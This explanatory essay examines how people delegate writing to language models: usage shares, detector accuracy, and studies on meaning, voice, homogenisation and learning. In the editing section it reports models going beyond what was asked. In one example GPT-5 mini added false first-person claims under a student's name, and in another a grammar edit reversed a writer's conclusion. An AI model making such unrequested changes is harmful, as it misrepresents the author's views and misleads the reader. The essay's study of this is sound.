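# Language models as writers, editors and translators: what is lost when writing is delegated

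## Three jobs a language model can do with a text, and what writing is for

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to an instruction called a prompt. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion. Many of them use it for ordinary prose such as emails, job applications, school essays, apologies, forum posts, scientific papers and translations. The case for doing so is that writing is slow, especially in a second language, and many people dislike it. But a text can do more than carry its content, and some of what else it does may be lost when a program produces the sentences. How much is lost probably depends on which job the person gives the model.

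### Writer, editor, translator

Suppose that Ines has promised to help her friend Dana move house on Saturday, and now she can't.

If Ines uses the model as a writer, she types "tell Dana I can't help with the move on Saturday" and gets back something like "Hi Dana! I'm so sorry, but something has come up and I won't be able to help on Saturday. I hope the move goes smoothly, and I can't wait to see the new place!" Ines supplied a name, a day and a refusal, and the model added an apology, an excuse, good wishes and something close to a promise to visit. She may agree with all of these additions, but she hadn't thought of any of them before she read them. She then only has to accept the text or adjust it.

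If Ines uses the model as an editor, she writes the first draft: "Dana I cant do saturday, dads back in hospital and im driving up friday night. I feel awful, I know you were counting on the van." The model then comments on the draft, corrects it or rewrites it. Light editing changes scattered words and sentences; here it would only add the apostrophes and capitals. Heavy editing rewrites several sentences in a row or adds passages, and might produce: "Hi Dana, unfortunately I am unable to assist on Saturday due to a family medical emergency. I sincerely apologize for the inconvenience." This version is correct and polite, but it no longer mentions her father or the van. It also loses most of Ines's voice, meaning the wording, stance and examples by which a reader could recognise a text as hers.

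In the translator role, the person supplies the full content, in another language or in rough form, and the model turns it into finished prose. Ines might write the whole message in Spanish, or talk into her phone while packing and ask the model to turn the transcript into a message. The hospital, the van and the guilt all come from her. The model still has to make some choices about meaning. If she wrote *me da mucha pena*, the phrase suggests sorrow in Spain and often embarrassment in much of Latin America, and the model has to choose one for the English version.

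### Where the borders blur

People rarely say whether they want a writer, an editor or a translator, and the verbs they use are a poor guide. A model asked to "edit this" can replace every sentence, which is closer to writing from a long prompt. The same problem arises when someone dictates for ten minutes and asks the model to clean up the result. If the model removes the false starts and adds punctuation, it has worked as a translator. If it turns one of three half-arguments into the main point, drops the other two and adds a link the speaker never made, it has done part of the writing. The speaker may not notice, because every idea in the text looks familiar.

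Researchers who try to count these requests run into the same difficulty. OpenAI publishes the instructions a language model uses to sort ChatGPT messages into categories. One set of instructions classifies "Please shorten this paragraph" as a change to text that the user provided, while another set in the same document gives "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of output "created primarily by the model". Both readings are reasonable. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots to change text the chatbots have just produced, puts correcting, shortening, rewording, translating and continuing a text into a single category, the revision request. In those conversations, the model often wrote the draft that the person is asking it to revise.

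It is more informative to compare what the person wrote before the model started with the resulting text, and to ask who decided the content and who decided the wording.

### How often people ask for each job

The most detailed evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. The US National Bureau of Economic Research issued it in September 2025. The researchers randomly sampled messages that logged-in adults sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample contained about a million messages, according to Sherwood News, and excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. A language model assigned each message to a topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no human read them.

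Writing accounted for 28.1% of all messages and about 40% of work-related messages. The table breaks down the 28.1%, with sample requests from OpenAI's sorting instructions. The figure for arguments and summaries is the remainder after subtracting the other four.

| Kind of request | Sample request | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or critique of the user's text | "Can you proofread my article for grammatical mistakes?" | 10.6% |
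| Personal writing or communication | "Compose an apology email to my boss." | 8% |
| Translation | "Translate I love coding to German." | 4.5% |
| Arguments and summaries | "Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln." | about 3.6% |
| Fiction | "Write a poem about the sunset." | 1.4% |

Harvard's D3, a research institute on digital business, reported that about two-thirds of work-related writing requests modify existing text, and concluded that ChatGPT is more an editor than a ghostwriter. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives the same fraction for all writing requests. This fraction seems to rest on a generous count. Editing and translation make up 15.1 of the 28.1 percentage points for writing, or 54%. Adding arguments and summaries brings the total to two-thirds, but OpenAI's instructions define that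 category as topics "not provided in detail by the user". A student who asks for the Lincoln essay, for example, has supplied no text to modify. It is safer to say that a little over half of writing requests start from text the user supplies, and that requests to draft something from a short instruction are also common.

Even the 54% is a rough figure. The translation label covers looking up how to say "Happy Birthday" in Hindi as well as translating documents, and there is no label for turning dictated notes into prose. Each message is also counted separately, so a letter that goes through six rounds of changes can count six times.

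The sample also has two larger gaps. It covers only consumer accounts, not the company accounts through which many people write their office email, and it stops in mid-2025. OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release that uses the same sorting instructions. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined the October 2026 files, which draw on a million consumer messages a month. Writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, and practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. OpenAI revised the figures for earlier months when it enlarged the sample, as Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, so the new series does not exactly match the 2025 paper. The files also group all writing together, so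 they don't provide a newer split between editing and drafting.

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of writing requests roughly quadrupled, even though writing fell from about 34% to 24% of all messages. The total grew between five- and sixfold, with work messages growing 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold.

There is less evidence about company accounts, but it suggests heavy use for writing. According to TechInformed, an OpenAI working paper about organisations found that more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing at least once in a week. ChatGPT's percentages also don't carry over to other chatbots. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), creative writing and editing made up 3.5% of conversations among the least active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, compared with 21.6% among the least active users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

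### What writing does besides inform

The one fact Dana needs from Ines's message is that there will be no van on Saturday, and every version above includes it. If writing only ever conveyed facts, as it does in a meter reading or a change of address, it would hardly matter who wrote the sentences.

Writing can also help people work out what they think. Someone who sets out to defend a policy may discover partway through that their reasons don't hold. Reading a finished defence doesn't require them to work out the reasons themselves.

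Writing can show effort. An employer learns something from a careful job application partly because an applicant with little interest wouldn't have bothered to write one. Economists call this a costly signal.

People can use writing to vouch for a claim. Someone who signs a report gives their word that it is accurate and can expect questions if it turns out to be wrong, which is roughly what philosophers mean by testimony.

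It can keep a relationship going. A thank-you note contains almost no news, yet people notice when it fails to arrive.

People also write to express themselves, as in a diary or a poem, where the wording is a large part of what they want to express.

The three roles may not affect these functions equally. Ines had already put whatever thought and regret she put into the message into her Spanish draft before it was translated into English. The person who wrote the one-line prompt may have felt a good deal of regret or none, and Dana can't tell which from the text.

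A further distinction concerns the writer's attitude. Writing is labour when the sentences are a means to something else, such as a permit, a sale or a pass mark, and the writer would gladly have the result without the work. Writing is self-expression when producing the sentences is part of the point, so that a finished text from elsewhere, however good, is no substitute. The line does not follow genre. One scientist treats the paper as paperwork that follows the experiment, and another treats it as the place where the argument gets made. Novelists, students and office workers differ among themselves too. Writer and reader can also disagree about the same text: Ines may regard her message as a chore while Dana reads it as a measure of the friendship. (OpenAI's usage data has a "self-expression" category as well, but it covers small talk, personal reflection and role-play with the chatbot,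 so its size says nothing about this.)

### How AI detectors work, and how often they err

Some of the evidence on delegated writing depends on AI detectors, which estimate whether a text, or part of it, came from a language model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the main designs. Commercial tools such as GPTZero and Pangram are neural networks that their makers train on human and machine text. Several open-source tools instead calculate how probable a text's words are under a language model, and classify very predictable text as machine-made. A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is a machine text that it misses. The better commercial tools now make few errors of either kind on text that is wholly human or wholly machine-written. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three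 of them, and The Decoder reported the results. On 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT's release, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. None of the three missed more than 0.7% of machine text from a simple prompt, though they missed more when the model had samples of an author's style to imitate. Flagging none of 495 passages does not prove a false positive rate of zero, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would get the same result about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would wrongly flag the work of 60 in every 10,000 honest students. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text. Even the commercial tools in that study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and every version of Ines's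 message is shorter than that.

Text that a person wrote and a model edited is harder to classify, partly because there is no agreed right answer. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) notes that its own benchmarks define edited text differently. Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict, and their false-positive rates depend on how researchers count it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates for the plain "AI" verdict, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted less confident verdicts. Detectors also disagree. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and half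 human. The tools disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Detectors are therefore much better at catching text a model wrote than text it lightly edited, and a model may still have corrected a text that a detector labels "human".

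## Essays handed to a model for editing: what happened to meaning and voice

To see what an editor did to a text, a researcher needs the draft and the edited version, and ideally a version that the writer revised alone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had all three for 86 essays. They also ran an experiment in which people wrote an essay with a model available, and analysed conference peer reviews. They conclude that models change both the meaning and the voice of people's writing. Their evidence on voice is strong, but the evidence on meaning is more mixed, and much of it depends on exactly what they asked the models to do.

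### An essay about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States and asked them to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to a control group without a model. They gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which participants could use however they liked.

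The researchers counted participants as light users if they said the model had produced less than 40% of their text and the chat log matched. That gave 28 light users and 27 heavy ones. Twelve of the 55 chose not to have the model write any of the essay. One light user asked for arguments that money brings happiness and then wrote the essay alone. One heavy user asked for an introduction, a paragraph on financial stress, a paragraph on research and a conclusion, then joined them together.

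Light users rated their essays much as the control group did. Heavy users said theirs were less creative and much less in their own voice. The voice result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), while the creativity result is borderline (p = 0.04, on one of five questions). Heavy users were still about as satisfied with their essays as the control group. They also reported about as much struggle, which is surprising if they delegated to avoid it.

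GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then classified every essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays were neutral, for example, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

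Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the essays fail to convey what the users really thought. That is hard to know, because the questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not money or happiness. The chat logs don't resolve this either. One heavy user whose essay took a middle position had asked the model for a thesis that money meets basic needs but can't bring true happiness. But the model had just listed some ideas, including that money matters less once basic needs are met. The user may have already held this view or taken it from the list.

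Another problem with the comparison is that the study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion may be more likely both to delegate the essay and to write a neutral one. Comparing all 55 people who had the model with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the rise across all 55 would be about 34%, and a difference that size could easily be chance in groups this small.

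Another language model classified the essays, which adds some uncertainty. One control essay argues that money can bring happiness "for some people", mainly when it pays for food, housing and medicine. Different judges could label that essay "for" or "neutral".

### Editing drafts that people had already written

The heavy users mostly had no draft of their own, so the model had little to distort. The editing test is closer to what a careful person might do, which is to write a draft first and then ask for help.

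The essays come from the *ArgRewrite V.2* collection (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). Before ChatGPT existed, 86 people, most of them students, wrote newspaper-style opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. Each writer then revised the draft after receiving an expert's comments on its strengths and weaknesses. First drafts averaged 516 words and second drafts 568.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which are small, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model with the expert's comments and again without them, using five instructions:

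| Name in the study | What the instruction asked for |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay. |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas "with more detail and depth". |

To measure how many words changed, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Suppose a draft reads "driving is fun" and the edited version reads "driving is enjoyable". The two texts have a vocabulary of four words:

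| | driving | is | fun | enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft (P) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Edited version (Q) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average of the two (M) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The divergence measures how far each text lies from the average of the two:

$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2\frac{Q}{M}$$

"Driving" and "is" contribute nothing, because P, Q and M are equal for those words and the logarithm of 1 is 0. "Fun" is twice as frequent in the draft as in the average, so it adds 1/3 × log₂(2) = 1/3 to the first sum. "Enjoyable" adds 1/3 to the second. The divergence is half the total of the two sums, or 1/3, which matches the share of words that are new. Identical texts score 0 and texts with no words in common score 1. Word order has no effect, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a divergence of 0.

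When people revised their own essays, the scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions with the expert's comments, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and it was the lightest editor of the three. GPT-5 mini's scores came to nearly three times the human level, with many essays above 0.7. (The plots call these scores "distances", a word that usually means the square root of the divergence. If so, the share of words replaced is smaller than the scores suggest, but the models still replaced far more than people did.)

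The models also changed the kinds of words used in the essays. In the models' general revisions, adjectives rose by 57% to 90% and pronouns fell by 40% to 60%, while people's own revisions typically changed each word class by less than 5%. Positive words became 37% to 54% more common, and negative words became 24% to 38% more common.

In one example from the paper's appendix, GPT-5 mini's edits put false first-person statements about real people under a student's name. The student's draft opens with friends skidding off a slippery road on their way to a roommate's birthday celebration, where the student was waiting. The draft gives no cause for the crash apart from the road. The general revision adds "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention. The "minimal" version adds that the accident "has haunted me". In the expansion, the student remembers the trip as "laughing, distracted,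 in a rush", despite not having been in the car.

The same student ended the first draft wary of self-driving cars, without arguing for any policy. GPT-5 mini's general revision supported "continued development and careful integration". The student's own second draft argued instead that society should not popularise the cars, and added points about lost jobs and inattention. The student's revision also changed the argument a lot, but it shows what the student thought after another round of work, information the model did not have.

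A grammar edit reversed the reasoning in another writer's conclusion. The draft said that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku's version says that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts its conclusion that America isn't ready. It also drops the "perhaps". A writer checking the result for typos could easily miss the reversal.

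### Did asking for grammar alone change the meaning?

That example is alarming, but it is only one sentence. To measure changes of meaning across all 86 essays, Abdulhai and colleagues used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which serve as coordinates, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. An essay about car crashes should therefore land nearer to one about road safety than to a biryani recipe. The researchers embedded each draft and its revision, reduced the coordinates to two dimensions, and drew an arrow from the draft to the revision.

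The arrows for human revisions are short and point in many directions. For most of the instructions, the models' arrows are much longer and nearly parallel, and they end in a region that contains no human essays.

The grammar edits are an exception, though the paper's summary rather obscures this by stating that models significantly alter meaning even when given expert feedback and asked only for grammar edits. The appendix gives a score for the size of the average shift. For grammar edits with the expert's comments, the scores were 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Without the comments, they were about a third as large, at 0.012 and 0.013.

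The comments probably explain the difference, because they covered more than grammar. In a sample from *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021), which uses the same essays, the expert tells a writer that their stance is unclear. A model given this comment along with "revise this essay for grammar" has two conflicting requests, and if it sharpens the stance, it is arguably doing what the expert asked. Few people who want their grammar corrected would attach a critique of their argument, so the version without comments is the better guide to ordinary use. It suggests that grammar edits usually change the content little.

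The "minimal" instruction is flawed in a different way because it told the models to rewrite the essay. On a second embedding model, whose scores run higher, these edits scored between 0.22 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for grammar edits. Claude Haiku even moved essays slightly further under the "minimal" instruction than when it expanded them (0.225 and 0.199, both with comments). The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of an instruction such as "correct the errors and leave everything else alone".

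Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of meaning. They reflect style as well as content, so replacing "cool" with "convenient" and removing every "I" can move an essay even if its argument stays the same. Swapping "perks" and "drawbacks", on the other hand, reverses a judgement but would probably barely change the embedding of the whole essay. The long arrows may therefore overstate how often the models changed the argument, and some of the worst changes may appear as short arrows.

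### Stronger models, and asking them to keep the voice

All the models in the study were small, and people who care about their prose might use a better one. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the closest test with stronger models. In March 2026, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. Each model received three separate instructions for every story: improve it, rewrite it, and improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". He then compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 features of style.

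When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%; one writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". First-person pronouns fell by 9%, and a measure of varied vocabulary rose by 53%. Dashes appeared in 26% of the originals and 72% of the rewrites.

To compare features, van Nuenen used Cohen's d, which divides the average change by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The average across the 13 features was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the size of the changes depended a good deal on the model.

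Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The long words and emotional vocabulary they added fell by about half, but most of the first-person pronouns they removed were still missing. Sometimes the request backfired. A person had described messaging a stranger whose username was "disgusting trash", and Claude's voice-preserving version added "Something inside me shifted", which sounds more like a novel than like the original.

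Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone, choosing the closest of the 300 originals. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but for less than 2% of the other two models' rewrites, not far above the 0.3% expected from guessing. The stories averaged only 244 words, which makes matching difficult. He also had no human editor's versions for comparison, and a strict newspaper editor might remove a lot of contractions too.

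On meaning, he reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Abdulhai and colleagues. He measured the similarity of originals and rewrites with a version of MiniLM, an embedding model they also used. The scores were between 0.84 and 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. He takes this as evidence that the rewriting changed form and not content. The two studies used different texts and different calculations, so both results can be right, but the conclusion depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A rewrite can be far closer to its original than to any random text and still contain a sentence the author would deny.

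Better models may not solve this by themselves. In programming, where it is easier to tell which changes were necessary, *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) finds that leading models asked to fix a bug often fix it and then restructure code that worked. Some of these models were among the best at fixing the bugs. For prose, *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models correcting learners' English routinely mix necessary fixes with changes that are a matter of taste.

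In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 81 people could put their own voice into a model's draft by editing it. Participants chose tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology, and listed some details. They wrote the text themselves for half of the tasks. For the other half, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft and they edited it until it sounded like them.

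By an automatic measure of style, participants' edits moved the model's drafts towards their own writing, and more so than towards other people's. But the edited drafts remained much closer to the model's style than to the participants'. Participants mostly rated these drafts as about as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Either the measure picks up traces of the model's style that don't matter to people, or people stop noticing a model's phrasing after working on it for a while. The study doesn't show which. Participants also invented details to protect their privacy, and people may be less particular about texts they won't use, such as vows for an invented wedding.

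### Texts by different people become more alike

A change that seems harmless in one essay can matter more when millions of people accept the same change. Researchers call it homogenisation when texts by different people become more alike in wording, style or opinion. In van Nuenen's study, Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments that found the same tendency when models helped with the writing itself. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model. Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other.

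Homogenisation can also remove signs of where a writer comes from. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts showed weaker traces of their writers' first languages after a model rewrote them. The study treats this weakening as an upper limit, since many researchers don't use a model or have it rewrite only parts. Some writers would be glad to lose these traces if reviewers hold them against a paper.

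Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether the convergence favours some writers over others. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. When these participants paused, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, which they could accept by pressing Tab. This is a mild form of the writer role, since the person starts the sentence and the model suggests an ending.

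The suggestions saved Indians about 35% of their time and Americans about 30%. They also made the two groups' texts more alike. The average similarity between them, again measured with embeddings, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% of the time with them. For the leave emails alone, which lack cultural references such as biryani or Thanksgiving, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

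The researchers compared texts each group wrote with suggestions to texts the other group wrote without them. Suggestions brought Indian writers closer to unaided Americans (d = 0.22) than they brought American writers to unaided Indians (d = 0.12). Both effects are small. The tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in many pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Part of the gap may come from Indian writers' heavier use of the model, which supplied 53% of the characters in their texts and 42% in the Americans'.

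Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence. If it did, errors should have fallen more among the Indian writers, and they didn't.

The difference is easier to see in individual texts than in the averages. Writing about Diwali without suggestions, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and setting off crackers for days. A text written with suggestions mentions lamps and fireworks but not the goddess, and it ends with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas. One participant writing without suggestions described making biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A text written with suggestions describes biryani as having "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote the texts being compared, so nobody knows what those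 who had suggestions would have written without them.

Suggestions may also have changed people's answers. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did. Agarwal and colleagues rightly say that the sample is too small to conclude much.

### Comments instead of rewriting

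If the trouble starts when the model's sentences replace the writer's, one remedy is for the model to comment on the draft and the writer to make the changes. The money-and-happiness experiment offers some support for this, since the essays of people who used the model lightly resembled the control group's. But those people had chosen to use it lightly, and might have written much the same essays without it.

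*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an AI assistant for revising essays in Microsoft Word. One answered in a chat window, often with whole rewritten passages. The other attached short comments to particular words and sentences, about 14 per task. The 22 participants revised sample essays with both versions, for eight minutes at a time, once to fix grammar and wording and once to improve the structure.

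For grammar and wording, people changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat window and 6.8% with the comments. They also pasted in more text at a time with the chat window, an average of 199 words compared with 35. One participant said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." With comments, people felt more in control and more like the main contributor. For structural revision, though, the amount of the essay that changed did not differ significantly between the two.

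The study shows that comments lead to smaller edits, but it can't show that they preserve a writer's voice or meaning, because participants edited sample essays from a college admissions test instead of their own work. It also didn't measure whether the essays got better, and some of the extra changes people made with the chat window may have been improvements.

Comments can also easily turn into rewriting. One light user in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues gave the model a draft and asked how to make its thinking clearer. The model replied with a list of suggestions, several of which included replacement sentences. In the draft, the writer had asked, more or less, whether the saying that money can't buy happiness "is truly factual". In the final essay, the writer asked "how accurate is this statement?" and continued with a sentence about "personal fulfillment", both copied word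 for word from the model's reply. A writer who wants to avoid this could ask the model to point out problems without proposing wording.

People in Lou and colleagues' study found the comments more work, rating their mental demand at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for the chat window. Several said they liked having to think about each change. But the study lasted only an hour, and people on a deadline may well prefer the chat window, which lets them paste.

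## Students writing with ChatGPT: whether the thinking goes with the writing

An editor can only distort a view that the writer already holds, but students often start an essay without one. Teachers set such essays partly so that students will make up their minds. A student who has ChatGPT write the essay may hand in good work without forming a view, remembering the material or practising how to argue. Many people think this is bound to happen because they regard writing and thinking as largely the same activity.

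### The argument that writing is thinking

The investor and essayist Paul Graham made the best-known recent version of the argument in *Writes and Write-Nots* (2024). He predicted that within a couple of decades few people will be able to write, because AI has removed most of the pressure to learn. He thinks this loss is worse than the disappearance of most blacksmiths, because "there's a kind of thinking that can only be done by writing". He quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." In 2025 the journal *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* published an editorial titled "Writing is thinking".

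The argument needs three premises:

- Some thoughts don't exist until a person tries to put them into sentences.
- Someone who has a model produce the sentences never makes that attempt.
- Nothing else the person does with the text, such as reading it over, makes up for it.

Graham also claims that, in the long run, the ability to form thoughts this way fades without practice. He compares it to physical strength. Most people's jobs once made them strong, but now only people who choose to exercise are strong.

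Joe Cruz, who chairs the philosophy department at Williams College, argued in the *New York Times* in September 2026 that the evidence for writing as the highest form of thought is "thin at best". Taibbi (2026) quotes the passage in order to mock it in *Writing is Good (He Said Controversially)*. Cruz would rather have students think aloud in debates and seminars. According to McKenzie (2026), in *Who Is Left Out if We Stop Writing?*, he lets them use AI on their papers as long as they can defend the papers live. Cruz reports that the results reassured him and that he suspected no student of handing over the substance of a paper. This is one teacher's impression, and a student who had done so would have tried to hide it.

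The evidence is better than Cruz suggests. In *Does writing really help us think?*, Pedro (2026) cites a review by Graham (a different Graham), Kiuhara and MacKay of 56 experiments and quasi-experiments in which students wrote to learn science, social studies or mathematics. Writing raised their learning by about 0.30 standard deviations, enough for the average student who wrote to outscore about 62% of those who didn't. Pedro's explanation is that writing forces people to select and connect information, and exposes gaps that stay hidden while a thought is vague.

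But the review measured how well students learned school subjects, which is not quite the same as how well they think, and it did not show that writing works better than talking. *In Defense of Writing (and Reading, and Conversation)* (Battelle, 2026) describes the two as entirely intertwined. Battelle teaches journalism students and requires both essays and oral presentations, and he notes that Cruz chose to make his case in writing. The first premise therefore looks right in a modest form, that writing is one good way to form thoughts. Graham's stronger version, that some thinking can *only* happen in writing, has much less support. The modest version is still enough to worry a teacher, because a student who delegates an essay probably isn't talking through the ideas instead.

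### What the MIT study measured

The best-known evidence on delegated essays comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a four-month MIT Media Lab study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025). The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Everyone kept the same condition for three sessions. For a fourth session, 18 of the 54 returned, and those from the ChatGPT group wrote unaided while those from the no-tools group used ChatGPT.

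Participants wore electrodes on their scalps for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The researchers measured connectivity, which is how closely the activity at one electrode is statistically related to the activity at another. They took strong, widespread connectivity as a sign of mental engagement. EEG can't show what a person is thinking or whether they will remember it next week.

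Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing. In the fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group who now wrote without it still showed weaker connectivity in some frequency ranges. The researchers concluded that relying on a model may do lasting harm, which they called "cognitive debt".

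Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think the data can't support that much. They calculate that a study like this would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same formula, the more usual 80% chance would still take roughly 100. They also object that the team may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how it chose them or fully describing how it corrected for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant even if the groups did not differ.

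The EEG results are also more mixed than the summary suggests. In the beta frequency band, Stanković and colleagues count more significant connections for the ChatGPT group than for the group without tools. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy, shifting attention or lack of motivation. Pasting in paragraphs is a different task from composing them, so we should expect the recordings to differ.

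The swap session bears most directly on lasting harm, but it is the weakest part of the study. Only 18 people took part, and they wrote on topics they had already seen, so familiarity could explain some of what they did. Worse, the paper contradicts itself about memory. According to the results section, people who moved from ChatGPT to no tools quoted more accurately, but according to the discussion and abstract, they quoted less accurately. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the session can't be used as evidence for or against lasting harm.

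The quoting result from the earlier sessions is more useful. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools. Stanković and colleagues cite this as evidence against the idea of cognitive debt, since a search engine is also an outside aid. But it fits the argument that writing is thinking, because people who look things up still have to compose their own sentences. Still, people may understand an essay they can't quote. The study's researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

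On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, Kosmyna and colleagues call the study preliminary. They note that they recruited from a few neighbouring universities and did not separate coming up with ideas from writing them down.

### Experiments in which the model wrote

A stronger test would give many people the same kind of task, take the model away, and see how they do alone. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, did this with 900 Chinese-speaking students and young workers. Each person first wrote a short essay unaided, as a baseline. They then wrote a longer one on whether to ban private cars from city centres or whether to adopt a four-day week. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of writing it:

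- The *no-AI* group wrote it alone.
- The *adopt* group had the model generate the arguments and paragraphs, with instructions to use them with minimal changes.
- The *own-position-first* group could not open the model until they had submitted a position and an outline. They then had to compare their points with the model's, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words.

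Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI. Two raters scored the reasoning from 1 to 7 without knowing who had done what.

| Group | Model's text kept without rewriting | Change in reasoning score, baseline to final essay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | −0.02 |
| Own position first | 32% | +0.17 |
| Adopt | 73% | −0.49 |

After adjustment for baseline ability and time spent on the final essay, the adopt group scored 0.38 points below the no-AI group, a small effect (d = −0.28). A randomly chosen member of the no-AI group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the adopt group about 58% of the time. The own-position-first group scored slightly higher than the no-AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

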